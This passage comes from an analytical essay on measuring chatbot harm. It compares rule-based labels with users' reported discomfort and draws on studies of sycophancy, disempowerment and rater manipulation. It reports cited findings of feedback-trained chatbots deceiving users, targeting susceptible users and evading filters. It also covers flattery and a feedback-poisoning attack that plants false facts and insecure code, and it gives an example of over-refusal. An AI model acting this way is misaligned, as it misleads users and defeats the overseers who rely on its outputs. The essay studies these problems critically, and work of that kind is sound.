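Countries' laws differ on what a policy should ban. *HatePRISM* (2025) examined 14 countries and found that all except the United States regulate hate speech, each with its own definition. Jiang and colleagues note that Austria and Germany require platforms to remove Holocaust denial. A company can vary its rules by country or apply the strictest law everywhere, which restricts speech that is legal in most places.

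Most rules in a policy go beyond the law, and the company's own norms have more influence on those rules. Jiang and colleagues suspect that American views have extra influence because most large social media companies have their headquarters in the United States. Companies often write their rules in English and then translate them, so any kind of abuse that the original writers didn't think of is missing from the translations too.

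Local examples can also show that a general rule is too blunt. Facebook once removed the famous photograph of Vietnamese children fleeing a napalm attack because it showed a naked child. Nearly everyone would support a rule against sexual images of children, but that did not settle what the rule should cover.

Regional rules and tests can fill some of these gaps. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri include prompts about caste, which standard hazard lists rarely name. They contrast their work with XSafety, an earlier benchmark that machine-translated prompts into ten languages. Those prompts had no regional focus. They also contrast it with IndoSafety, which covers harms specific to Indonesia. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's prompts still started in English, so insults that work only in Tamil are probably missing. They replaced or dropped references that were too local to translate.

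Scores from regional tests are harder to compare, since a model may fail more Indonesian prompts than Indian ones only because the Indonesian prompts are harder. Regional tests also need local reviewers. In *JuICE* (2026), LLM judges found at most 48% of the cultural errors that residents of four countries had identified in AI-written text. *JuICE* measured errors rather than harms, but LLM judges that miss awkward cultural references may also miss insults.

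A workable compromise is to use the same broad categories everywhere, such as threats and the sexual exploitation of children, and let definitions, examples and some additional rules vary by region. This reduces the influence of one country's norms without requiring a separate policy for each region. Jiang and colleagues favour more local rules but warn that too much variation would make enforcement fragmented and inefficient.

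### When the local majority approves of the harm

The case for local standards is that people know the harms in their own society better than a company abroad does. But a local majority can also approve of mistreating a minority. Suppose a chatbot tells a Dalit man, whose community is at the bottom of India's caste hierarchy, that marrying a woman of higher caste would shame both families. If most local raters agree with the chatbot, a majority vote will label the reply harmless, however much it hurt him.

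A policy based on majority reactions can also cause harm by flagging too much. If most raters in a country find any mention of gay couples offensive, such a policy would stop a chatbot from answering a gay teenager's questions about relationships.

Jiang and colleagues argue that a value is not right just because people accept it, and point out that some places accept death sentences for LGBTQ people. Davani and colleagues also see a conflict between cultural values and fairness to marginalised groups. They recommend working with the communities concerned and relying on international efforts to protect human rights. They also caution in *D3CODE* that a group's tendency to flag more or less content does not by itself justify a different policy for that group.

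A defender of local standards could reply that human rights also need interpreting, and that a foreign company would again be the one interpreting them. This is a fair objection to letting the company decide alone, but a poor defence of majority rule. The Dalit man is as local as the neighbours who approve of the remark, so a policy that treats the majority's view as the local culture favours them over him.

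Companies could let regions add protections but not remove them. That would keep a global ban on caste insults in force, but it would not help a gay teenager in a region that bans mentioning gay couples, because that ban would also count as an added protection. The global policy would need to protect minorities' access to information as well as protect them from abuse.

Reporting the reactions of targeted groups separately would at least make such conflicts visible. This isn't possible for caste or sexual orientation with the largest cross-country dataset, from Davani and colleagues. They used categories recognised in every region, so they did not analyse caste, and sexual orientation was too sensitive to ask about. Where answering that question could put someone in danger, researchers may have to consult organisations that represent the group instead of collecting its members' ratings.

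## Which harms go unfelt, and which discomfort is harmless?

User-reported discomfort is a good guide to harm only if harmful outputs upset people and harmless ones do not. Philosophers have examined a similar assumption in criminal law, where lawmakers must decide whether to ban conduct that upsets people but does them no other damage.

### Harm and offence

The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill held that the state may restrict someone's liberty only when necessary "to prevent harm to others" (quoted in Pomona College's *Feinberg on Offense Notes for April 5*). A speaker in an Open University recording points out that this principle, read strictly, gives no grounds for banning public indecency.

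In *Offense to Others*, a volume of *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law*, Joel Feinberg (1988) argued that preventing shock, disgust or revulsion is also a relevant reason for bans. Simester and von Hirsch (2002), in *Rethinking the Offense Principle*, give the example of a couple who have sex on a bus. A passenger across the aisle suffers no harm in the usual sense but may still be entitled to object.

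Feinberg did not require people to have good reasons for taking offence, but he wanted lawmakers to weigh the offence against the reasons for allowing the conduct. They should consider how intense and widespread the offence is, how easily people could avoid it, how much the conduct matters to the person doing it, whether that person could do it elsewhere, and what value it has for society. A pornographic film in an adult cinema is a less serious offence than the same film on a public screen, because people can choose not to go in.

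A felt-harm label usually records only how strongly a user felt harmed. Collecting labels from many people also shows how common the reaction is, but neither measure shows whether the AI's reply did any good.

Simester and von Hirsch object that Feinberg still gives too much weight to dislike. In their example, a man wearing a garish orange tie has no reason to take it off just because it irritates a stranger, but a host who had told her guests how much she hates the colour could fairly complain. Similarly, a user who dislikes a chatbot's exclamation marks has only a preference, while one who has twice asked it to stop has a reason to object. The argument has less force for developers than for lawmakers, because a criminal ban condemns people and removing exclamation marks does not. But a harm rate that included complaints about punctuation would still be misleading.

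Researchers who measure harm by user-reported discomfort can make two errors. They can count trivial or even useful discomfort as harm, and they can miss harm that the user enjoys or doesn't notice. Simpson points out in *Prevent harm, allow offence?* that people can suffer damage to their health, finances or social standing without knowing it.

### Harm that pleases the user

Some of the best evidence on harm that users enjoy comes from research on sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to agree with or flatter users too much. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested how often 11 language models approve of what users have done. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with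 the poster in 51% of cases on average.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict from the forum and read an AI-written reply that approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with an approving or a disapproving chatbot. These participants were paid, but because the conflicts were their own, they resemble affected users much more closely than third-party raters do.

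The table shows how average ratings differed after approving replies, compared with disapproving ones.

| What participants rated | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Quality of the reply | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

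In the remaining experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply. Those participants rated it higher than participants who thought it came from an AI, but approval affected both groups' judgement of the conflict about equally.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported two of the experiments, with 1,604 people, in a preprint of the same title. In it, participants described the approving AI as objective about as often as they did the disapproving one, so many probably did not notice the flattery. Nobody asked them whether the reply had hurt them, but people rarely complain about a reply they rate highly. A developer who looked only at users' reactions would have chosen the approving chatbot. Policy labels would probably not have helped, since few written rules forbid taking a user's side in a quarrel.

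It is less clear how much harm the approving replies did. The researchers measured participants' intentions just after the conversation and didn't track whether anyone lost a friend. They also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, only one told to treat the user's actions as justified and one told to treat them as unjustified, so part of the gap may come from the critical version persuading people to apologise. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The imagined conflicts are better evidence on this point, because outside readers had agreed that the poster was wrong.

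The person harmed most by a reply may be outside the conversation. If a chatbot persuades a man that he owes his sister no apology, she is also an affected user because the reply is about her, but she never sees it, so she cannot report it.

### Asking now or asking later

A user who is pleased with a reply may feel differently after acting on it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They focused on conversations with what they call disempowerment potential, which could give the user false beliefs or in which the user hands over moral judgements or important personal decisions to the chatbot.

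Claude models used written definitions to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, so their labels resemble policy labels. A severe risk of false beliefs, the most common kind of severe case, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300.

To find out what affected users thought, the researchers took a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that those users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

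| What the classifier found | Share of thumbs-up ratings |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe disempowerment potential, of any kind | Above the overall average |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above the overall average |
| Signs that the user had made a moral judgement at odds with their own values | Well below the average |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | Well below the average |

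Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then came back and said "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. But most of the users who had adopted conspiracy theories or other false beliefs still held them, and some had ended relationships or lost money because of these beliefs.

The low ratings for actions and moral judgements partly result from the method. The classifier often identified these cases because users expressed regret, and someone who has just expressed regret is unlikely to press thumbs-up. People who regretted their actions but never told Claude are missing from the data, so the ratings don't show how often bad advice leads to regret. Each rating also applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply.

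The study still gives developers a reason to ask users about a reply more than once. A button under the reply records the user's reaction before they have acted on the advice, for example by sending a message or spending money. Training a chatbot on those reactions may encourage more advice of the same kind. A survey a few weeks later could ask whether the user followed the advice, what happened next, and finally how they feel about it.

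Later surveys would have their own errors. Users may blame the chatbot when good advice turns out badly. Waiting a few weeks also wouldn't help with a user who still believes that the neighbours are spying on them, because that user would probably rate the chatbot positively again.

### Reports from family and friends

People around a user sometimes notice that something is wrong when the user cannot. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 accounts of mental health harm that people linked to chatbots. A support group, The Human Line Project, had collected the accounts through an online form between August 2025 and February 2026. Users wrote 95 of them, and the other 90 were second-hand, mostly from close relatives and partners. Pairs of raters with clinical experience read each account and found descriptions of delusions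 in 102.

| What the account described | First-hand (95) | Second-hand (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of insight (not recognising that something is wrong) | 22% | 60% |
| Isolation | 31% | 84% |
| Relationship breakdown | 19% | 48% |
| Belief that the AI was conscious | 17% | 46% |
| Compulsive use of the chatbot | 21% | 4% |
| Chatbot confirmed the person's beliefs | 38% | 26% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21% | 1% |

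Relatives and friends more often described changes in the person's life, such as withdrawing from other people, while users more often described what the chatbot had said and how hard it was to stop using it. This is probably because relatives had read little of the conversation. A study that relied only on families would have found almost no cases of chatbots encouraging harm, and one that relied only on users would have found much less isolation.

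The form's wording explains some of the gap, because it included direct questions for relatives and friends about whether the person had become isolated and had called the AI conscious. The second-hand accounts may also cover more severe cases. Four of them describe a suicide, which the user could not have reported. The two columns cover different people, so they don't show how a user and a relative would describe the same events. Collecting both accounts of each case would be a better test.

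Nobody verified the accounts, and people chose whether to submit them, so the accounts cannot show how common such harm is or whether chatbots caused it. The raters also found delusions hard to identify from short descriptions, and their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.52.

Unlike a third-party rater, a relative or friend knows what the person was like before, but they can still be wrong. A father who dislikes his daughter's new religion might call it a delusion and blame the chatbot she discusses it with. His report is a good reason for someone to examine the conversation, with her permission, but it shouldn't by itself determine whether the conversation is labeled harmful.

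Users who lose insight can sometimes describe the loss, but usually only after they have regained some insight. Eight of the 95 first-hand accounts described a recovery. Developers who rely on users' reports may therefore learn about such cases late, and may never hear from users who don't recover.

### Discomfort that does no harm

Suppose a man pastes his lease into a chatbot and asks whether he can move out in March without paying more rent. The chatbot points to a clause that commits him until September. He is upset and might press thumbs-down, but the reply has saved him from signing a second lease. Any honest answer would have included the bad news, because it comes from the contract.

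A useful test is to compare the reply with the best alternative. If the chatbot could have given the same information more kindly, the extra hurt is a fair complaint. The reply to the bereaved woman is worse by this test than the reply about the lease. She did ask, and the reply is accurate, but she can no longer act on the information, and the chatbot could have told her the truth without turning straight to paperwork.

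Refusals are harder to judge from the user's reaction. Suppose a man asks how to read his girlfriend's messages without her knowing. The chatbot refuses, and he feels accused. His discomfort is real, but the refusal protects her. Suppose a woman then asks how to check whether someone has put tracking software on her own phone, and the chatbot refuses because the question mentions spying. She may feel just as accused, but the refusal leaves her in danger. To distinguish these cases, a rater has to consider what each person asked for and who would be affected. Complaints about refusals are still useful for finding cases like hers, as long as raters don't count every complaint as harm.

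A challenge to a user's plans can also be both unpleasant and useful. Suppose a woman says she will put her savings into her brother's restaurant, and the chatbot asks how she would pay her rent if it closed. She wanted encouragement and finds the question insulting. If she hadn't thought about the rent, the question may help her more than encouragement would have.

The experiments by Cheng and colleagues offer some evidence that criticism can help. Participants rated disapproving replies lower than approving ones, but 75% of those who received a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault when they wrote to the other person in the conflict, compared with 50% after an approving reply. However, the critical chatbot had instructions to disapprove regardless of what the user had done. Used more widely, it would also push blameless people to apologise, so a developer should not take discomfort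 as a sign of good advice.

### Rules written for an average user

A policy rater would probably pass the replies about the lease and the restaurant, because they break no rule. But policy labels can miss harm too, when a reply that is safe for most people is dangerous for the person who receives it.

*Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare* (Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues) gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot how to get in shape for a big event. The chatbot recommends losing one or two pounds a week, eating slightly less and not going below 1,200 calories a day. This advice is reasonable for a healthy 27-year-old runner but could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has few friends and has just finished treatment for anorexia.

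The researchers collected answers to common questions about health and money from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable user might be in debt, chronically ill and isolated. An LLM judge, OpenAI's o3, used written criteria to score each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and again with a profile.

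| | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health advice | 5.0–5.1 | 5.1–5.4 | 4.0–4.5 | 2.8–3.0 |
| Financial advice | 4.6–5.0 | 5.4–5.8 | 4.4–4.9 | 2.9–3.2 |

The ranges cover the three models' average scores. For highly vulnerable users, scores for the same answers fell from about 5 (safe) to about 3 (somewhat unsafe). For users with low vulnerability, the generic score was slightly too strict.

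The models had not seen the profiles when they wrote these answers, so the researchers also tested questions that included up to five facts about the user, such as income, debt or health. Scores for highly vulnerable users rose to almost 4, still about a point below the scores the judge gave without a profile. It made little difference whether the researchers chose the facts professionals considered most relevant or those users said they would be most likely to mention, because the two lists were nearly the same.

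These scores are a judge model's ratings, not measurements of harm. No affected user took part, and the researchers did not compare the ratings with those of human experts. Telling the judge that a user is ill, poor and isolated may also lower its scores, even for answers that suit that user well. A good check would be to see whether it scores answers written specifically for vulnerable users as safe. The researchers trust the direction of the difference more than its size.

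A better policy could close part of the gap, for example by requiring a chatbot to ask about eating disorders before it gives advice on losing weight. But such questions would slow down the many users who don't need them, and some people would not answer truthfully. Felt-harm labels would not solve the problem either, because the 17-year-old might be delighted with the advice.

### The evidence only the affected person has

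Some distress counts as harm even if it has no further effects. Simpson includes the severe distress that threats, harassment and emotional abuse cause. In his view, offence differs because it depends on what the person happens to believe or value, while a victim of harassment is the target of hostile behaviour. He doesn't think severity alone separates the two, because a believer may be as distressed by mockery of their religion as someone else is by harassment.

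By this reasoning, the Replika users who reported panic attacks after unwanted sexual messages had already been harmed, and researchers would not need to find a later loss. But hostility is hard to attribute to a chatbot, so it is more practical to ask whether the output was directed at the user and would distress most people in that position. The reply to the bereaved woman probably meets both conditions.

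*Offensive Conduct* (1990), a philosophy dissertation, defines harm as a setback that reduces a person's resources or ability to function. Under this definition, offensive conduct is only sometimes harmful. A month of poor sleep would count as harm, but an evening of irritation would not. Researchers could apply this idea by asking people who report distress whether it affected their sleep, work or relationships.

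The affected person also has evidence that rule writers lack. Suppose a man's late father beat him throughout his childhood. When the man earns a degree, a chatbot congratulates him and adds that his father would have been proud, which ruins his day. A third-party rater would call the remark kind, and nobody could have written a rule against it in advance. Even a detailed user profile would probably leave out the abuse. If he reports the reply, the developer learns that guessing at a dead parent's feelings can hurt people.

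The company that made the chatbot would often be the one deciding whether a user's discomfort is good for them, and it has an interest in dismissing complaints. One way to limit that power is to ask users later, "Looking back, are you glad the chatbot told you this?" Their answers could distinguish the man with the lease, who might say yes, from the bereaved woman, who might still say no.

Even the study of disempowerment relies on the user's own standards. Sharma and colleagues define a harmful action as one that conflicts with the user's values rather than an outsider's idea of a good life. Much of their evidence for such actions came from what users said afterwards.

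A report of hurt is much more informative than the absence of one. Someone who says a reply hurt them is probably right about the hurt, though they may be mistaken about its cause. When a user reports nothing, they may be unharmed or may not have noticed the harm yet, so the developer would have to look for other evidence, such as what the user did next or what their family saw.

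## Who can manipulate each label?

Someone who says a reply hurt them is usually telling the truth, but this is less certain when the report has consequences. A prankster may want to corrupt a chatbot that learns from complaints, and a company may want its harm rate to fall before a launch. A chatbot that developers train to earn good ratings can also learn to influence the people who give them.

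### Outside users

A small group can distort a felt-harm rate by filing false reports, because genuine reports are rare. In August 2022, Meta opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and a list of reasons for disliking a reply. According to *BlenderBot 3* (2022), early users flagged 0.04% of the smaller model's replies as rude or inappropriate, and 0.16% of the larger model's. In roughly the first three months, according to *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023), users marked only 2,272 of about 2.7 million replies as inappropriate, so a few dozen people filing false reports could have doubled the count.

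It is hard to say how many of the 2,272 reports were false. Paid crowdworkers judged the same replies and, by majority vote, called 45.8% of them good. The figure was 50% in conversations that looked hostile, meaning a safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of the messages, and 44% in the rest. Xu and colleagues took this small gap as a sign that even hostile users often gave genuine feedback. The crowdworkers were third parties, so their disagreement with a user doesn't show that the user lied.

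False ratings do more damage when developers train on them. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed that feedback from one ordinary user can change what a model tells everyone. Their simulated attacker could only send prompts and vote on the replies. After training on the attacker's ratings mixed with ordinary ones, a small open model learned invented facts and false financial news, and wrote code with a known security flaw. On multiple-choice questions about things that do not exist, it chose the attacker's answer up to 65% of the time, compared with 5% before training. Its score on a general knowledge test changed little, so a routine check would probably have missed the attack.

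Having many honest users may not offer much protection, because the attack's success depended more on the number of hostile ratings than on their share of the total. But the attack was weaker when the model answered in its own words. Insecure code still appeared in 60% of those answers, while false facts and news rarely did unless the attack was much larger. Hillel and colleagues could not test commercial developers' safeguards. Their attacker voted for preferred answers rather than pretending to be hurt, although a chatbot trained on complaints would be vulnerable in much the same way.

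Policy labels resist false reports better than labels based on user-reported discomfort. A trained rater compares the reported output with the rule, so a false report wastes the rater's time but shouldn't change the label. Outsiders usually have to disguise text to fool a guard model, for example by misspelling an insult. *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms* (Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues, 2024) describes other risks, which the researchers explored in workshops with 18 people, including moderators and people who regretted sending abusive messages. The participants designed an imaginary phone keyboard that warns users about toxic messages. The researchers did not observe real misuse, but they predicted that some groups might treat a warning as proof that an abusive message would hurt, make a game of triggering warnings, or feed the system false data.

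### Defences that can silence honest users

One defence is to track how reliable each rater is. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested this with simulated users who labelled messages safe or unsafe. Their filter trained a model on some of the labels, used it to predict the others, and discarded labels that didn't match the prediction. A stricter version also discarded all labels from users whose labels failed this check too often. The table shows how many errors a safety classifier made after training on the remaining labels. In every row but the first, half of the users were hostile.

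| What the hostile users did | No filter | Filter on labels | Filter on labels and users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hostile users | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Gave the wrong label 80% of the time | 31% | 19% | 12% |
| Called everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 10% |
| Called everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% |
| Sent only disguised abuse and called it safe | 21% | 31% | 28% |

Users who called everything unsafe most closely resemble a false reporting campaign, and the stricter filter worked well against them. Both filters made results worse when hostile users sent only disguised abuse, because the filters had no correctly labelled examples of such messages to learn from. The filters also discarded some labels from honest users.

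Every message in this test had a correct label, but reports of felt harm have no correct answer to be checked against. Suppose 3% of a chatbot's users belong to a religion that the chatbot often jokes about, and half of the replies they rate are such jokes, which they report as harmful. A model trained on everyone's ratings will predict that the jokes are harmless, so these users will disagree with it about half the time. A filter that removes anyone who disagrees with the model more than 40% of the time will discard all their complaints, including those about other subjects.

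Xu and colleagues applied a filter of this kind to BlenderBot's ratings. It raised their reward model's accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%, but they measured accuracy only on messages where three crowdworkers agreed, so the test can't show whether the filter removed sincere minority views. A fairer reputation score would depend on whether users give the same answer when asked again, though a careful liar could also do that.

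Rate limits, which cap the number of reports each person can file, stop a single prankster but not a group with many accounts. They also restrict the people with the most to report. If Replika had accepted three reports a day, a user who received twenty unwanted sexual messages would have looked the same as one who received three. Accepting every report and counting the people affected is better. Systems that discount sudden bursts of similar reports can also discount real complaints, because a burst may come from an organised campaign or from a community that the chatbot has just insulted.

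Developers can also survey a random sample of users, which prevents attackers from volunteering and avoids the bias that honest volunteers introduce. Sharma and colleagues used randomly chosen conversations to estimate how common disempowerment was, and cautioned that conversations users had chosen to rate might over-represent problems. But a random sample can miss small groups. If one user in 1,000 belongs to a particular minority, a survey of 2,000 people will include two of them on average, with a 14% chance of including none. Developers can recruit extra people from small groups if it is safe to ask who belongs to them.

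### The model being trained

A chatbot can manipulate its raters without intending to, because training strengthens whatever earns good ratings, and misleading replies sometimes do. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They had language models play the users and rate their conversations with a small, already safety-trained Meta model. The researchers then trained the Meta model towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst, and repeated the process.

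Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In conversations about personal problems, the chatbot encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. When a booking failed and the user couldn't see the error, it claimed the booking had succeeded. It played down the risks when users asked whether to try something harmful, and agreed with extreme political views.

At first, all the simulated users rewarded such replies. In the setting about personal problems, the researchers then made only 2% of the users susceptible. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and still gave the others appropriate advice. It identified the susceptible users from background details in the prompt that described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but it also learned to target them without those details. This would be difficult to find in practice, because a random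 sample of 100 conversations would include only about two with susceptible users, and those users would have given the chatbot a thumbs-up.

Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little, even when they made up 75% of it. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and started talking users out of their trips, for example by mentioning bad weather. The filter worked much like a policy label, and the chatbot learned behaviour that passed the filter and satisfied users.

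Scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language often did not change after the harmful training. Adding safety examples improved the scores without fixing the behaviour, so a developer who relied on the scores would have thought the examples had worked.

All the users in the study were simulated, and the researchers designed them to reward harmful replies. They argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real people rate replies this way, which is plausible given how much people like flattery.

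Later work found that the risk depends heavily on the setting. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models in three of the same settings, with half of the simulated users susceptible. Larger models exploited susceptible users less when acting as a therapist (a correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation), but more when giving advice about risky behaviour (0.81) or discussing politics (0.72).

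Larger models seemed to respond better to clear warnings, such as a description of the user as vulnerable. They were also better at noticing when someone was seeking approval, and they exploited it. Safety training offered some protection, since two models without it behaved about as badly in the therapy setting as the smallest models with it. But most safety benchmarks did not predict which models would become harmful. The largest model had only 14 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for leading systems.

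There is some evidence from real users, though the behaviour was much milder. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot to earn heart reactions. The most strongly trained version received 28% more hearts. It also said "bye" about four times as often, sometimes when the user didn't want to leave, because people tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation. The researchers found this by reading the replies, since judging by the number of hearts alone, the training looked successful.

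In another Meta project, *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a reward model preferred a new chatbot version's replies 70.7% of the time, but a measure of how much people used the chatbot fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a preference rate above 65% as a warning sign.

People can also fail to notice when a chatbot steers them. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) cites an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which AI advisers had a hidden objective. The odds that participants chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. This suggests that labels based on user-reported discomfort would miss such steering. It isn't evidence that training on ratings produces the behaviour, because the researchers supplied the objective.

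### The institution that owns the evaluation

A company can change its policy labels by rewriting the policy, without changing its system or misleading any rater. In January 2025, Meta replaced its hate speech policy with one on "hateful conduct". The new policy allows allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation, which the old one banned. A post calling gay people mentally ill therefore stopped being a violation, although it could hurt a gay teenager as much as before. Meta's stated reason was to allow more debate, but violation counts from before and after the change still don't measure the same thing.

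Small technical choices can also change a reported rate. Xu and colleagues classed a BlenderBot conversation as hostile if the safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages. By that rule, 60,128 of 227,637 conversations were hostile, or 26%. A lower limit would have raised that rate. The researchers called their choice fairly arbitrary and published figures for other limits, but a company that reports a single rate could choose the limit that gives the most favorable figure.

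A company can also train a system to satisfy the exact wording of its policy. If a rule says that replies to bereaved people must not assign blame, the chatbot could learn to tell the woman whose father died, "You are not to blame, but he might well have lived if you had called at once." A policy rater might find no violation, even though the reply would hurt her. Evaluators should keep the test conversations private but publish the rule, because keeping it secret would be unfair to users.

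Companies also decide which measures to keep. The *CharacterFlywheel* team added and removed measures during development and says it did so for efficiency. Nothing suggests it was hiding bad results, but a reader who sees only the final list of measures cannot tell whether a company dropped one because of its results.

The institution has just as much control over felt-harm labels. If it changes "Did the chatbot upset you this week?" to "Did the chatbot seriously harm you?", the rate of reported harm will almost certainly fall. It can move the question to a page that few people open, or stop asking. It can also choose to measure a reaction that suits its business. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because hearts predicted whether new users would come back. Hearts are a reasonable measure of what people enjoy, but a missing heart does not show that a reply hurt someone.

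### Cost, detection and audit

| | Felt-harm label | Policy label |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to outside users | Low: a false report takes seconds | Higher: they have to mislead a trained rater or guard model |
| Cost to the institution | Low: it can reword or drop the question | Low: it can rewrite the rule |
| Best way to detect a change | Ask a random sample the old and new questions | Label the same outputs under the old and new rules |
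| Who can audit it | Anyone who can reach the users | Anyone who has the outputs and the full policy |

Policy labels are easier to audit in principle, because an outsider can repeat the labelling. Majumdar and colleagues did this with public Bluesky posts. But chatbot conversations are mostly private, so outsiders usually have to rely on outputs the company selects. An auditor could ask for a fixed random sample and relabel it whenever the policy changes. Any difference in the labels would come from the new rule or from inconsistent raters, and relabelling some outputs under the old rule would help show how much came from each.

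Individual false reports are hard to expose because nobody can prove that a stranger was not hurt. But outsiders can run their own surveys without the company's permission, as Lee and colleagues did with American teenagers. These surveys matter because a company may not publish its own results. Instagram's survey slides, for example, became public only as a court exhibit. However, independent surveys rarely identify which outputs caused the discomfort.

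Manipulation by the model is the hardest kind to detect with either label, because the user may be pleased and the reply may break no rule. An auditor who reads only complaints and flagged outputs will miss such manipulation, so the sample should also include conversations that users rated highly.

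## What does a model learn from each label?

Even if nobody manipulates the labels, developers have to decide what a model should learn from them. Developers can use labels to change what users see in two ways. They can train a reward model, whose scores are then used to change the main model, or a guard model, which blocks some of the main model's inputs or outputs without changing the main model itself.

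Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *PKU-SAFERLHF*, collected both safety labels and comparisons between answers in one project. More than 28 annotators, helped by AI, marked 265,000 question-answer pairs as safe or unsafe under written guidelines. A guard model trained on these labels was 93% accurate. Annotators also compared answers to the same question and recorded separately which was more helpful and which was safer. If someone asks how to get an effective poison, telling them is more helpful than refusing but less safe, and a single label for the "better" answer would hide that conflict.

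From comparisons like these, a reward model learns scores that predict which of two replies a rater will prefer. *CharacterFlywheel*, Meta's account of training characters for people to chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, uses the standard formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two outputs have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. If one scores a point higher, its chance is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the labels. The main model then learns to produce whatever scores highly, including habits that no rater meant to reward.

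A guard model affects users more directly. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, classifiers screened every prompt sent to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for topics such as cybersecurity and biology, and a flagged prompt never reached the model. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model answered instead. Developers using the API got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback. A complaint about such a refusal is about the guard model's labels, so retraining the main model would not help.

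### How majority labels erase a minority's objection

Suppose ten third-party raters judge four replies, and two of the ten use wheelchairs.

| Chatbot's reply | Wheelchair users who object | Others who object | Majority label | Share objecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls a wheelchair user "inspiring" for buying groceries | 2 of 2 | 0 of 8 | Harmless (0) | 0.2 |
| Says a lawyer achieved a lot "despite her wheelchair" | 2 of 2 | 0 of 8 | Harmless (0) | 0.2 |
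| Tells a user that nobody would miss him | 2 of 2 | 8 of 8 | Harmful (1) | 1.0 |
| Gives a museum's opening hours | 0 of 2 | 0 of 8 | Harmless (0) | 0 |

The wheelchair users object to both remarks about wheelchairs but are outvoted each time. The remarks therefore get the same majority label as the opening hours, and a model trained on these labels learns that the remarks are just as harmless.

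A soft label records the share of raters who objected. If *s* is that share and *p* is the model's predicted probability of an objection, training usually minimises

loss = −[s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p)]

which is lowest when *p* equals *s*. The model therefore learns to predict 0.2 for the remarks about wheelchairs and 0 for the opening hours. Training on all ten labels separately has the same effect, because the average loss is identical. If the developer subtracts the predicted share from the reward, the chatbot will tend to avoid such remarks when another reply is otherwise as good.

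Comparisons work the same way. If 80% of raters prefer reply A to reply B, a reward model trained on every vote learns to score A about 1.4 points higher than B. If the model is trained only on the majority's choice, the gap keeps growing during training, as it would if every rater had preferred A.

Soft labels include raters' mistakes as well as their objections. But random mistakes would be as common for the opening hours as for the remarks about wheelchairs, so with enough examples a model can still learn which remarks attract extra objections.

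Later stages can also override the minority's objections. A guard model that blocks only replies with a predicted share above 0.5 will let both remarks through. If the other eight raters find "inspiring" kind, a reward for warmth may outweigh the penalty. A share of 0.2 also doesn't show who objected. Developers who want to protect a particular group therefore need that group's ratings separately, or predictions for individual raters like those Li and colleagues made with GPT-4.1.

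An experiment in *CharacterFlywheel* suggests that developers don't need to discard items that raters disagree on. Three annotators judged which of two replies was more engaging, and the team trained reward models on different versions of their labels. On test pairs where all three annotators agreed, accuracy was 70.9% after training only on unanimous pairs and 70.6% after training on every label, including conflicting ones. Without this training it was 66.8%. However, the labels concerned engagement rather than harm, and a test on unanimous pairs cannot show whether the model learned anything about minority views.

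### Training on people's own reactions

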